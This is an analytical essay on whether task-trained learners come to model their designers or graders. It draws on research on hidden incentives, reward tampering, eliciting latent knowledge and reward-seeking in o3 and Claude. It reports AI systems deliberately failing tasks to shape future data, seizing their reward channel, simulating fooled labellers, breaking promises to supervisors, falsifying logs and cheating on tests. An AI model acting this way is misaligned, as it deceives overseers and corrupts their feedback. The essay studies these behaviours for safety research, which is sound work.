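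In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model both proposes and solves tasks, so its training objective includes choosing tasks. However, it doesn't have to infer the designer's goal from the tasks, because its reward as proposer already trains it to pursue that goal. The solver's role is still narrow. In the version that *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes, the solver earns reward for answering the question it receives, while the proposer earns reward for making tasks difficult.

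| Set-up | Memory between tasks | Objective covers the next task? | When the tasks react |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIRED protagonist | Recurrent memory meant for finding the way within a maze | No | After a training update |
| AdA | Cleared when the task changes | No | When archive scores change |
| RLVE | None, since the model answers each problem separately | No | After enough attempts at 90% accuracy |
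| Self-play, as solver | None, since the prompt contains one question | No | As the proposer learns |
| Self-play, as proposer | Earlier tasks can appear in the prompt | Yes | As the solver learns |

Only the proposer, which is the designer, comes close to meeting all the conditions. A learner could meet them if its training sequence contained many tasks and its own results on them, and it had to predict each new task before attempting it. The standard set-ups leave out that prediction, so their success gives little evidence about whether a learner would learn to model a reactive designer.

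### Learners that change their own future data

An objective that covers many tasks can also reward a learner for manipulating the generator. For example, the generator that raises the level after three successes and lowers it after a failure might train a learner that always succeeds up to level 5 and always fails at level 6. If the learner does its best, it succeeds three times at level 5, fails once at level 6 and drops back to level 5, so it solves 75% of its puzzles. If it deliberately fails its third puzzle at level 5, it drops to level 4, returns to level 5 after three successes and repeats the cycle. It then solves five puzzles out of six, or 83%, and never attempts level 6. If the objective covers only one puzzle at a time, the learner has no reason to fail deliberately, because it would lose the reward for that puzzle.

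*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that such a short-sighted objective isn't always enough protection. It calls an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as though it wouldn't. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the loss or reward stays the same.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if its prediction for one particular number is above 0.5, the other number has no variance on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but lowers the error later. Plain gradient descent almost never led the learner to do this.

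Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often gave up present accuracy to make their future data easier to predict. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) derives a similar trade-off mathematically for a learner whose stated objective does include its effect on the data. That learner accepts a larger squared error in return for less uncertainty in future data.

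The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current round and takes one point from the next, so always cooperating averages 0 and always defecting averages −0.5. The agent's objective counts only the current round, so it should defect. It did under ordinary training, but population-based training often produced cooperation, especially with large populations and frequent replacement.

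This is partly because the replacement step can compare learners over longer periods than their own objective covers. That can't be the full explanation, because some cooperation appeared even when replacement happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so benefits from its earlier move. In a separate experiment without a population, Q-learning settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only with a specially chosen starting state and initial memory, so it shows only that the failure is possible.

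The agent's policy in the second test was a single number that set its probability of defecting, so it could not represent the environment or a designer. Training can therefore select for influence over future tasks even when the learner does not represent what produces them. For the same reason, deliberate failure in a curriculum would be weak evidence that a learner represents its designer's goals.

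They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Recommending an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the recommendation interested them. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner must be fairly capable before selection can exploit this incentive. Because the researchers built these effects into the simulation, the results don't show how large the effects would be for real users.

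As a remedy, they moved learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefited another learner. This made behaviour in both tests nearly normal again, although up to 20% cooperation remained when populations were small and replacement was very frequent. It did not noticeably reduce the changes in the news simulation, where the copies diverged as their users changed. Developers could create a similar selection effect by using an adaptive curriculum and keeping the training runs that score best over many tasks, even if each learner is rewarded only for the current task.

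## Predicting reward and modelling where it comes from

The usual curricula don't train a learner to predict its next task, but many reinforcement learning systems do learn to predict reward. Somebody decided what earns reward, so predicting it might seem to call for a model of that person. A network could, however, represent any one of these without the others:

- The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into a number. The puzzle team might give 1 point for reaching the exit and subtract 0.01 for every step.
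- The delivery process is whatever works out the number and passes it to the learner, such as a program that writes it into a memory cell, or a person who presses a button.
- The designer's purpose is the reason for having that rule, which here is to teach planning.

To see the difference, suppose a bug makes the program also give 1 point whenever the agent stands still for ten steps. The delivered reward no longer follows the rule the team meant to write, but the team's purpose hasn't changed. A network trained on the delivered rewards will learn to predict the points the bug adds.

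### How MuZero uses predicted reward

MuZero, which DeepMind built to play Go, chess and Atari video games, is a standard example of model-based reinforcement learning. An agent of this kind learns a model of its environment and plans with it. MuZero's network makes three kinds of prediction:

1. It converts recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that stands for the current situation.
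2. From a hidden state and a possible action, it predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
3. From any hidden state, it predicts the value (the total reward still to come) and which actions look promising.

A search program then uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions. A two-step plan scores r₁ + γr₂ + γ²v, where r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards, v is the value of the state in which the plan ends, and γ is a discount on later reward. With γ = 0.9, a route that gives no reward at either step but ends in a state worth 0.8 scores 0.65. A route that gives a reward of 0.2 on the first step only and ends in a state worth 0.4 scores 0.52, so the search favours the first route.

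Training pushes MuZero's predicted rewards towards the rewards the agent received, and its predicted values towards the outcomes that followed. Training doesn't require the hidden states to reproduce the screen. Machado explains in lecture slides that MuZero models only value, policy and reward, and so avoids learning everything about how the environment changes. Dreamer, another model-based system, learns to reconstruct its observations, so its training also pushes it to encode scenery that never affects the score.

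The slides also cover value equivalence. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates to the agent's value estimates. A model that included the puzzle team and its reasons would therefore be equivalent to one that included only the exit and the step cost, provided both predicted the same rewards and the same consequences of each action. MuZero's training does not favour the model that includes the team.

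### Why a coded reward needs no author

The mathematics is simple when the reward is a fixed function of the state S and the action A. Once a predictor has both, the reward R has no uncertainty left, so

I(R; purpose | S, A) ≤ H(R | S, A) = 0.

A network that has learned the rule "1 at the exit, minus 0.01 per step" predicts every reward perfectly, whether a teacher, a games company or a random program wrote it. Knowing the rule's purpose can't improve those predictions.

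This result assumes that the network has already learned the reward function and can observe everything the function depends on. Representing the team's purpose could help if the team wrote a new reward function for every game. Suppose each game gives reward for one of four objects, and the team always picks the one that is hardest to reach. A network that treats the objects as equally likely needs 2 bits of information to predict which one is rewarded, while a network that always predicts the hardest one needs none. But the rule "the hardest object to reach is rewarded" saves the same 2 bits and, like the line-of-sight rule, doesn't mention teaching.

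### The argument that a capable agent would model the delivery process

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably consider where its reward physically comes from and then interfere with it. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (Cohen, 2022) defends their conclusion and examines its assumptions one by one.

In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Two models of the reward fit this arrangement: a distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and a proximal model, in which reward equals the number the camera records. While nothing blocks the camera, both models predict the same reward at every step, so more steps don't change the odds between them.

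An agent can test which model is right by putting a paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. Suppose the agent considers the models equally likely and expects to run for another 1,000 steps. If the proximal model is right, keeping the paper there adds 0.4 points per step, or 400 in total, so the expected gain is about 200 points. The test might take one step away from useful work. An agent that planned only a step or two ahead would have much less to gain, and Cohen considers short horizons a possible safeguard.

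The argument that such agents would be catastrophic rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model.
4. Testing the two models against each other is possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
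6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 5 and 6 affect whether the agent could take control of its reward when people want to stop it. Whether it would model the process that delivers reward depends mainly on assumptions 1 and 3, and Cohen concedes that assumption 3 probably fails for an agent that has only played chess. "The world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a much shorter description than one that includes the Earth, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records who won.

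That concession applies to most designed task streams. The puzzle network's data contains walls and keys but no computers, so describing the proximal model would take many extra bits without improving any prediction. Cohen expects advanced agents to be different because they will work in the real world and will often start from a pretrained model of it. Even with estimates he deliberately biased towards optimism, he gave only a 25% chance that assumption 3 would fail for at least 35% of such agents. One person's estimates for systems that didn't exist are weak evidence, but the reasoning about description length seems sound.

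Unlike an agent, a pure predictor can't put paper in front of the camera. It can't tell the two models apart unless its data happens to include an accident, such as a fly landing on the lens. Cohen makes a similar point about an agent that knows it will never observe its reward again. Such an agent can't test the models, so it is rational for it to act on a weighted average of the two.

Neither model includes the designer's purpose. The distal model describes what the reward is supposed to measure, and the proximal model describes the camera. An agent could be certain of the proximal model without representing why anybody pointed a camera at the box. If people deliver the reward, the agent would have to model them to predict what they will do, but it could predict when somebody will press a button without representing what pressing it is meant to achieve.

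### Whether agents trained by reward pursue it

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes the assumption that training by reward produces an agent that wants reward. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, presumably those for recognising trash and picking it up. Turner argues that even if the robot later learns that the button controls its training, it has no reason to press it, because training never strengthened thoughts about doing so. A robot that cares about clearing trash would even avoid the button, since pressing it would change what the robot cares about and leave the trash on the floor.

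A common reply is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as such.

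Cohen's reply concerns agents that have to learn quickly. He imagines an agent that plays each of a long series of unfamiliar video games 50 times. To play well, it has to use its first attempts at each game to find out what produces reward, then act on what it learned. He argues that this amounts to deliberately optimising reward, and that an agent that had found this strategy useful in games would consider it elsewhere. The example shows that training on varied tasks encourages a general habit of working out what produces reward, but not that the agent would extend this habit to memory cells and cameras, because in each game it only needs to find what produces reward within the game.

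Turner accepts part of this. He writes that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward, because they help with solving mazes and writing sonnets alike, while each task strengthens its own special skills only narrowly. But he thinks the same training selects just as strongly for simply doing the rewarded activities. Task diversity may therefore make a general concept of reward more likely, but neither of them offers an experiment to show by how much.

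The two arguments also apply to different kinds of system. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of training a model to plan with. Cohen's argument concerns agents that use a learned model to plan over the long term. MuZero is closer to Cohen's agents because its search explicitly looks for high predicted reward. But its model of chess includes only what happens on the board, so the search can find reward only by winning. Turner grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward, would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI.

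Most of this dispute is about what agents want. Turner could be right about his robot's motives even if a network contains an accurate model of where its reward comes from. The robot does represent the delivery process, since it models the button's effect on its training. An agent's starting point also matters. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed agents built from pretrained language models, and he has since dropped one of his arguments because such models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. A domain-restricted system would have to form that concept from its tasks.

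### When people supply the labels

The case for modelling a grader is stronger when the grader is a person, because people's judgements are less regular than a coded function. In the best-known analysis, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, then predicts what the camera will show. Some plans might only make the diamond look safe, for example by putting a screen in front of the lens. The predictor has to encode the screen somehow to predict the footage correctly.

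To get at this information, the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?". People label the answers for clips that they understand, and training fits the reporter to the labels. Two quite different reporters could result:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
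- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss if every label is correct. Their answers differ when a plan is too subtle for people to follow. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

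A direct translator and a human simulator fit the labels equally well when the labels are all correct, but mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 clips, and the diamond is gone in 1,000 of them. In 200 of those, the thief has left a glass copy, and the labellers always answer that the diamond is still there. The direct translator's prediction depends only on whether the diamond is gone, so the best probability it can give to the wrong label is 200/1,000, or 20%. Its average loss is then 0.72 bits for each missing diamond, or about 722 bits in total. The human simulator predicts that a convincing copy will fool the labellers, so its loss is zero.

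This works only if the mistakes are systematic. If the labellers had mislabelled 200 of the 1,000 clips at random, no reporter could tell which labels would be wrong, so simulating the labellers would not help.

Christiano and colleagues write that if people ever make mistakes, the learning process would favour the human simulator. That is true if only the loss counts, but it may not be if description length counts too. Suppose the simulator takes 5,000 bits more to describe than the translator. If it saves only 722 bits on the data, the translator gives the shorter total. With 100,000 similar clips, the simulator would save about 7,220 bits and give the shorter total. Adding the rule "answer as if a glass copy were the diamond" to the translator may be better than either. The rule might take only 50 bits, and it removes the same errors without any model of a person. Simulating the labeller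 becomes the shortest option only when it replaces more than 100 such rules. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a large and varied set of human errors favours a model of the grader much more than one repeated error does.

Even a perfect human simulator represents what the labellers would believe, not why anyone wants to keep the diamond. Although this falls short of representing the designer's goals, it is the kind of content that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. Language models have learned a great deal about people before training with a grader begins, and some frontier models now reason explicitly about their graders.

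### Complexity and capacity

Developers might try to keep training from favouring the human simulator by adding a penalty to the training objective. Christiano and colleagues examine several such penalties, assuming that the labels contain no errors. For each one, they look for a case in which training would still favour the human simulator.

| What the developers penalise | Why this should favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
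| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity | It needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, not a whole model of a person | The dictionary grows with the predictor, but the model of the person doesn't |
| Computing time | It can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached | The training questions may be easy enough for a simulated person to answer quickly |
| Use of late stages of the predictor's computation | It can stop once the diamond's fate is settled, without waiting for the finished footage | What a person will believe is sometimes settled before the truth is |
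| Working with many different predictors | It depends on the details of one predictor, while a simulator needs only the footage | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and answer nonsense for any other |
| Inconsistent answers across clips | Honest answers are consistent without extra effort | A simulator may find a cheap way to look consistent |

The complexity penalty could make an honest reporter harder to find as the predictor becomes more capable, even though the predictor contains more of the truth. A small predictor might represent the vault as solid objects, which are easy to translate into human terms. A larger one might use molecules, and a still larger one atoms or fields. If each extra layer added 500 bits to the dictionary needed for translation, and a model of the labeller took 2,000 bits, simulating the labeller would become the shorter option after four layers.

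The clearest example of the third row of the table is a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but nobody can yet tell whether it will be stolen. A reporter under pressure to stop early could therefore give the labellers' answer at once.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, ran a contest for better strategies and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists counterexamples to the main families of ideas. One family looked directly for signs of a human simulator, for instance by testing whether another model could use the reporter's activations to predict what people would do. The counterexample is a simulator scrambled so that nothing else could use it, which might still be simpler than the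 direct translator. If so, a probe that found no model of the labeller in a network would not prove that the network lacked one.

Another proposal relied on continuity. Suppose a thief raises a screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator's answer should barely change from one attempt to the next, while a human simulator's answer flips as soon as the screen moves too fast to see. But small changes in a predictor's activations don't always represent small changes in the world. If the predictor stored facts as sentences, adding "not" would be a small change that reversed the meaning.

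These counterexamples show that such failures are possible, but not how likely they are. Christiano and colleagues wanted a strategy that would work however the predictor was organised, so they rejected a strategy if they could conceive of one case where it failed. To find out which kind of reporter usually results from training, an experimenter would have to train some reporters on labels with known errors and compare their answers on clips where the truth differs from what the labellers believe.

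### Building the designer into the agent

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, doesn't wait for a model of the designer to appear. It builds one in. The agent treats the reward function it receives as evidence about a different one, the true reward function, which it never observes. It assumes that the designer picked the written function from a limited set because it would lead to good behaviour in the training environments:

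P(written | true) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the true reward that an agent would earn in those environments by following the written function, and β sets how reliably the designer picks a good function. β plays the same role as α in the model of a teacher who chooses examples. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true function.

Suppose the team writes a reward for maps with floors, keys and doors, and the agent later meets lava. The written function assigns lava zero. It gives a short route across the lava 8 points and a detour 6, so an agent that maximizes the function as written crosses the lava. Inverse reward design treats the zero as uninformative, because no training map contained lava and any value would have worked equally well on those maps. If the agent initially assigned equal probability to lava being harmless and to it subtracting 10 points, those probabilities stay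 the same. The short route is then worth 3 points on average and −2 at worst, so the agent takes the 6-point detour.

If lava had appeared in the training maps, the same zero would have been good evidence that the team considered it harmless. Interpreting the zero therefore means reasoning about what the designer was trying to achieve and which situations they had in mind. Learning to predict the written reward would never require this reasoning, because zero is the correct prediction either way.

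Cohen describes a related design, adapted from a proposal by Shah and colleagues (2019), in which the agent has no reward function to interpret. The agent assumes that someone deliberately arranged its starting environment to promote a goal, and it infers the goal from the arrangement. For the puzzle team, this would mean looking at a map and asking what someone who had put the walls there would want.

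Both designs need a list of what the designer could have done instead. The lava example works because the calculation includes other reward functions that the team might have written. If every function on the list gave lava the same value, the agent could learn nothing from that value. Cohen reports that he tried and failed to specify such a list satisfactorily, even in theory. A predictor that learned about its designers from the task stream alone would also lack this list, because the stream contains only the tasks they chose.

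## What frontier language models trained on designed tasks show

Cohen and Turner both acknowledged that training on many kinds of rewarded tasks might strengthen a general concept of reward, but neither had an experiment that showed how much. Frontier language models now provide some evidence. Their developers first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning on large collections of designed tasks, such as programming exercises that a grader scores by running tests. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can search it for references to the grader.

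### Reasoning about feedback outside the scenario

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Schoen works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might reason about what hidden tests could check. This counts as metagaming even if there are no hidden tests.

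One study examined part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the rate at which the model stated that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment tests, so the model can't have learned to make these remarks by practising on such tests. On capability evaluations, which consisted of hard engineering tasks, the rate stayed at zero. An automated monitor that checked the model's reasoning found that metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of evaluation.

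A model that reasons for longer has more room to mention anything, including graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya therefore looked at tests in which the number of reasoning tokens hardly changed during training. In one of these, Log Falsification, which pressures the model to falsify records, the share of samples with metagaming still rose steadily, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

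However, the model may not have learned anything new about tests. Over the same period, it did not get significantly better at telling test transcripts from real ones when the researchers asked it to. They suggest that training changed how readily the model used the distinction, not its ability to make it.

Another comparison supports this. In one test, the model finds out that it is being evaluated and that a high score will block its release. References to the evaluation became more common over training, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block release. Both versions tell the model that it is being evaluated, but only the first gives it a possible reason to score badly on purpose.

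Written reasoning does not reliably show what a model represents. Between the end of this training and o3's release, a period that included safety training, metagaming on Log Falsification fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had started to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing about the grader while still taking it into account.

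### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and introduces a test for it that doesn't rely on what the model writes about its grader. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example. When a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

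Beliefs stated in a prompt make a poor general test, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test and respond to that instead. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into the weights:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite style.
2. They train one copy of the model to predict these documents, and a second copy to predict documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
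3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses a given style.

The documents describe only what the grader and the other party want. They never describe how AI models respond, because if they did, the model could simply imitate that behaviour.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

Here f is a feature of the code, ¬f is its opposite, G is the grader, D is the other party, and R is the share of programs with feature f. For example, f might be a list comprehension, which builds a list in a single line of Python, and ¬f a loop that does the same job. If the copy that believes the grader prefers comprehensions uses them in 80% of its programs and the other copy uses them in 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the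 other party and zero for a model that ignored both.

The design includes an opposing party because learning what the grader prefers can change a model's other beliefs. A model that learned only that the grader prefers comprehensions might infer that users prefer them too, and write them to please users. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favours comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law and switched to comprehensions.

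A rate that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, so they mostly report the gap in log odds:

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)).

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 80% is as large as a rise from 80% to 94%, since both multiply the odds by four.

### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different points in the same capabilities training. They used three neutral features of coding style and four parties: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The four parties form six pairs, and each pair was combined with three features and two directions, so every checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies.

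The average gap over 14 coding tests rose for every pair that included the grader. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Pair | Probability that the gap grew |
| --- | --- |
| Grader and users | 1.000 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 |
| Grader and European law | 1.000 |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 |
| Users and European law | 0.980 |
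| OpenAI's leadership and European law | 0.835 |

The pairs without the grader are controls, because their gaps should also have grown if training had simply made the model more responsive to anyone's preferences or better at absorbing documents. One control gap probably did grow, as users gained relative to European law with a probability of 0.980. But the control gaps changed much less than the grader's, so a general change like this can't explain most of the rise in the grader's gaps.

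The rise also varied between tests. On short Python tasks, the probability that the grader rose relative to each other party was at least 0.99. On tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the probability that it rose relative to users was only 0.171, so it probably fell relative to them.

Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' contents more often in their reasoning, which could have widened the gap without any change in what the model was trying to do. When Højmark and colleagues counted only samples whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the grader's average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair. This check is weaker than the probability suggests, because on ten of the 14 tests it kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's samples.

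The most worrying result is that the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded at the last checkpoint than at the first. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the task. The last checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the first checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the last checkpoint and by about two at the first. A similar difference appeared on Log Falsification.

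### Models with known dispositions

To check whether their method would find reward-seeking in any model, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the party the model was trained to please. On the other three tests, the method correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and leadership, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users.

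Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the user-pleasing model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training moved the copy towards users without fully reversing that preference. Their explanation is plausible, but it gives reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size. Changes are also more reliable because one party's documents might be more persuasive than another's, which would bias every checkpoint in the same direction.

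Two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, provide a more independent check. Redwood trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and both learned to cheat on the tests that scored them. In the experiments with list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. Redwood separately had the impression that its training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. These models are more relevant to the question of task streams than the three loyal models, because they were changed by training on scored tasks rather than on examples of someone pleasing an authority.

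### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, apparently with only modest effects on its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, citing the card, report that a monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

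Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both models reports that grader awareness increased during training, varied by type of coding environment and was lower in ordinary use. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card also reports that linear probes could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit for reward from harder ones, and that this difference in the activations grew over training. They add that when Anthropic's researchers shifted activations away from the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

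The Claude results combine probes with an intervention. However, Højmark and colleagues point out that these results concern the model's awareness of a grader and don't directly measure whether the model follows the grader when that conflicts with someone else's wishes.

### What the scored tasks changed

The evidence from o3 and Claude supports the claim that training on scored tasks can make a model represent its grader more and use its beliefs about the grader more. The evidence for increased use is stronger. In the contrastive experiments, the researchers supplied the beliefs in English and measured how far the model acted on them. The rising gap therefore shows that reinforcement learning made the model act on these beliefs more, but not that the tasks had taught it what its grader wanted. The evidence that the representation grew comes mainly from the probes on Claude.

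We can also learn little from these results about the effects of task diversity or model size. Later o3 checkpoints had trained for longer and were also more capable. Højmark and colleagues expect grader-tracking to grow with more reinforcement learning because it is useful in many different environments, which resembles Cohen's argument about an agent that plays many video games. Testing that explanation would require training models for equally long on narrow and broad sets of tasks. The contrastive results on o3 also come from a single training run, although Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming rose in more recent runs too.

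### Why a system without human text might differ

All of these models had trained on human text before they attempted the scored tasks, including many descriptions of exams, examiners, software tests and AI companies. This background showed in the reasoning that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, where the name "Redwood" appeared even more often than "OpenAI". The model seemed to use "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. It almost certainly learned that association from text about Redwood Research, since a scored programming task gives no reason to invent the name.

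The concept of a grader, like that of a designer's goal, takes fewer extra bits for a language model than for a domain-restricted system, which would have to build it from the tasks alone. Højmark and colleagues call the grader, user and developer natural abstractions that any capably trained model has strong reason to represent. That is reasonable for a language model, which exchanges messages with users and trains on text about developers. But a network that has processed only grid puzzles has no users to represent, and no experiment here tests whether it would represent a grader.

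In reinforcement learning, the grader scores the model's own answer, so information about the grader can help the model choose an answer that scores better. But when a network predicts recorded puzzles, the next cell is already either a wall or a floor, and knowing that log loss will score the prediction doesn't help the network determine which it is. Metagaming could therefore be common in models trained with reinforcement learning and absent from pure predictors, even if both trained on the same puzzles.

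What a grader rewards is not the same as what a designer wants. The contrastive experiments deliberately separate the two, and o3 moved towards the grader's preferences when they conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership. The grader's gap therefore does not measure how well a model represents its designer's goals.

A model can represent both what the leadership wants and what will pass the tests, yet act on only one. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, the last checkpoint's reasoning included the statements that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that the unit tests would fail if the model kept its promise. The model then broke the promise. But the information about the leadership came from the synthetic documents rather than being inferred from the tasks, and it concerned how the model should behave, not why anybody had chosen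 those tasks.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave the same task training to a model that had not been trained on human text. The closest available comparisons are between stages of one model's training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for instance, compares checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after several kinds of later training, including one for reasoning. This can show which later stage changes the model's awareness of being tested, but even the earliest checkpoint had already been trained on human text.

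Researchers couldn't run o3's training on a network with random weights, because the tasks are in English and the network would earn almost no reward. They could instead train one network on human text and another on non-linguistic data, then train both with the same grader on tasks both can attempt, such as the grid puzzles. If only the first network developed a representation of the grader, the concept would probably have come from human text. If both did, rewarded tasks would be enough to produce it. A second pair of networks, trained only to predict recorded puzzles and solutions, would show whether the reward was necessary.

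## Removing signs of purpose from a task stream

A developer who doesn't want a system to represent its designer's goals can try to keep evidence of those goals out of the tasks. There are two main ways to do this:

- Procedural randomization draws features of the tasks from a random generator. For the grid puzzles, a program would place the walls, key and exit by chance. This removes Ana's and Ben's habits from those features.
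- Designer blinding keeps the people who make or select tasks from knowing what purpose the system is to serve. Ana and Ben would still draw the maps, but nobody would tell them that the network should learn planning. This stops them from fitting the maps to that purpose.

Blinding and randomization each leave some traces in the tasks. Blinding Ana to the purpose doesn't remove her liking for top-row exits or any goal of her own, such as making the puzzles fun. Someone who knows the purpose also has to write her instructions, and "draw maps on which the obvious route fails" would reveal much of it. Randomization removes Ana's habits, but someone still has to choose the generator's settings. A developer could combine the two methods by having a blinded person choose the settings.

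### A limit on what the stream can reveal

Suppose that the goal G affects the stream only through the generator's settings S, and chance decides everything else. Then, for tasks X_1 to X_n,

I(G; X_1…X_n) ≤ I(G; S) ≤ H(S).

So the whole stream reveals no more about the goal than the settings do. If the generator has ten on-off switches, it has 1,024 possible settings, and H(S) is at most log2(1,024), or 10 bits. The stream then reveals at most 10 bits about the goal on average, however many tasks it contains. More maps help a network infer the settings, but once it has inferred them exactly, further maps add no information about the goal.

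For example, suppose the only switch makes walls dense or sparse. A team that wants to teach planning chooses dense walls 90% of the time, and a team that wants to test memory chooses them 10% of the time. If the two goals are equally likely, the setting gives 0.53 bits of information about the goal. Even after a million maps with dense walls, an ideal predictor would assign only a 90% probability to planning. If the team set the switch by tossing a coin, the maps would give no information about the goal.

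Even ten bits can single out one of 1,024 equally likely goals. Making the settings independent of the goal therefore gives better protection than limiting the number of settings.

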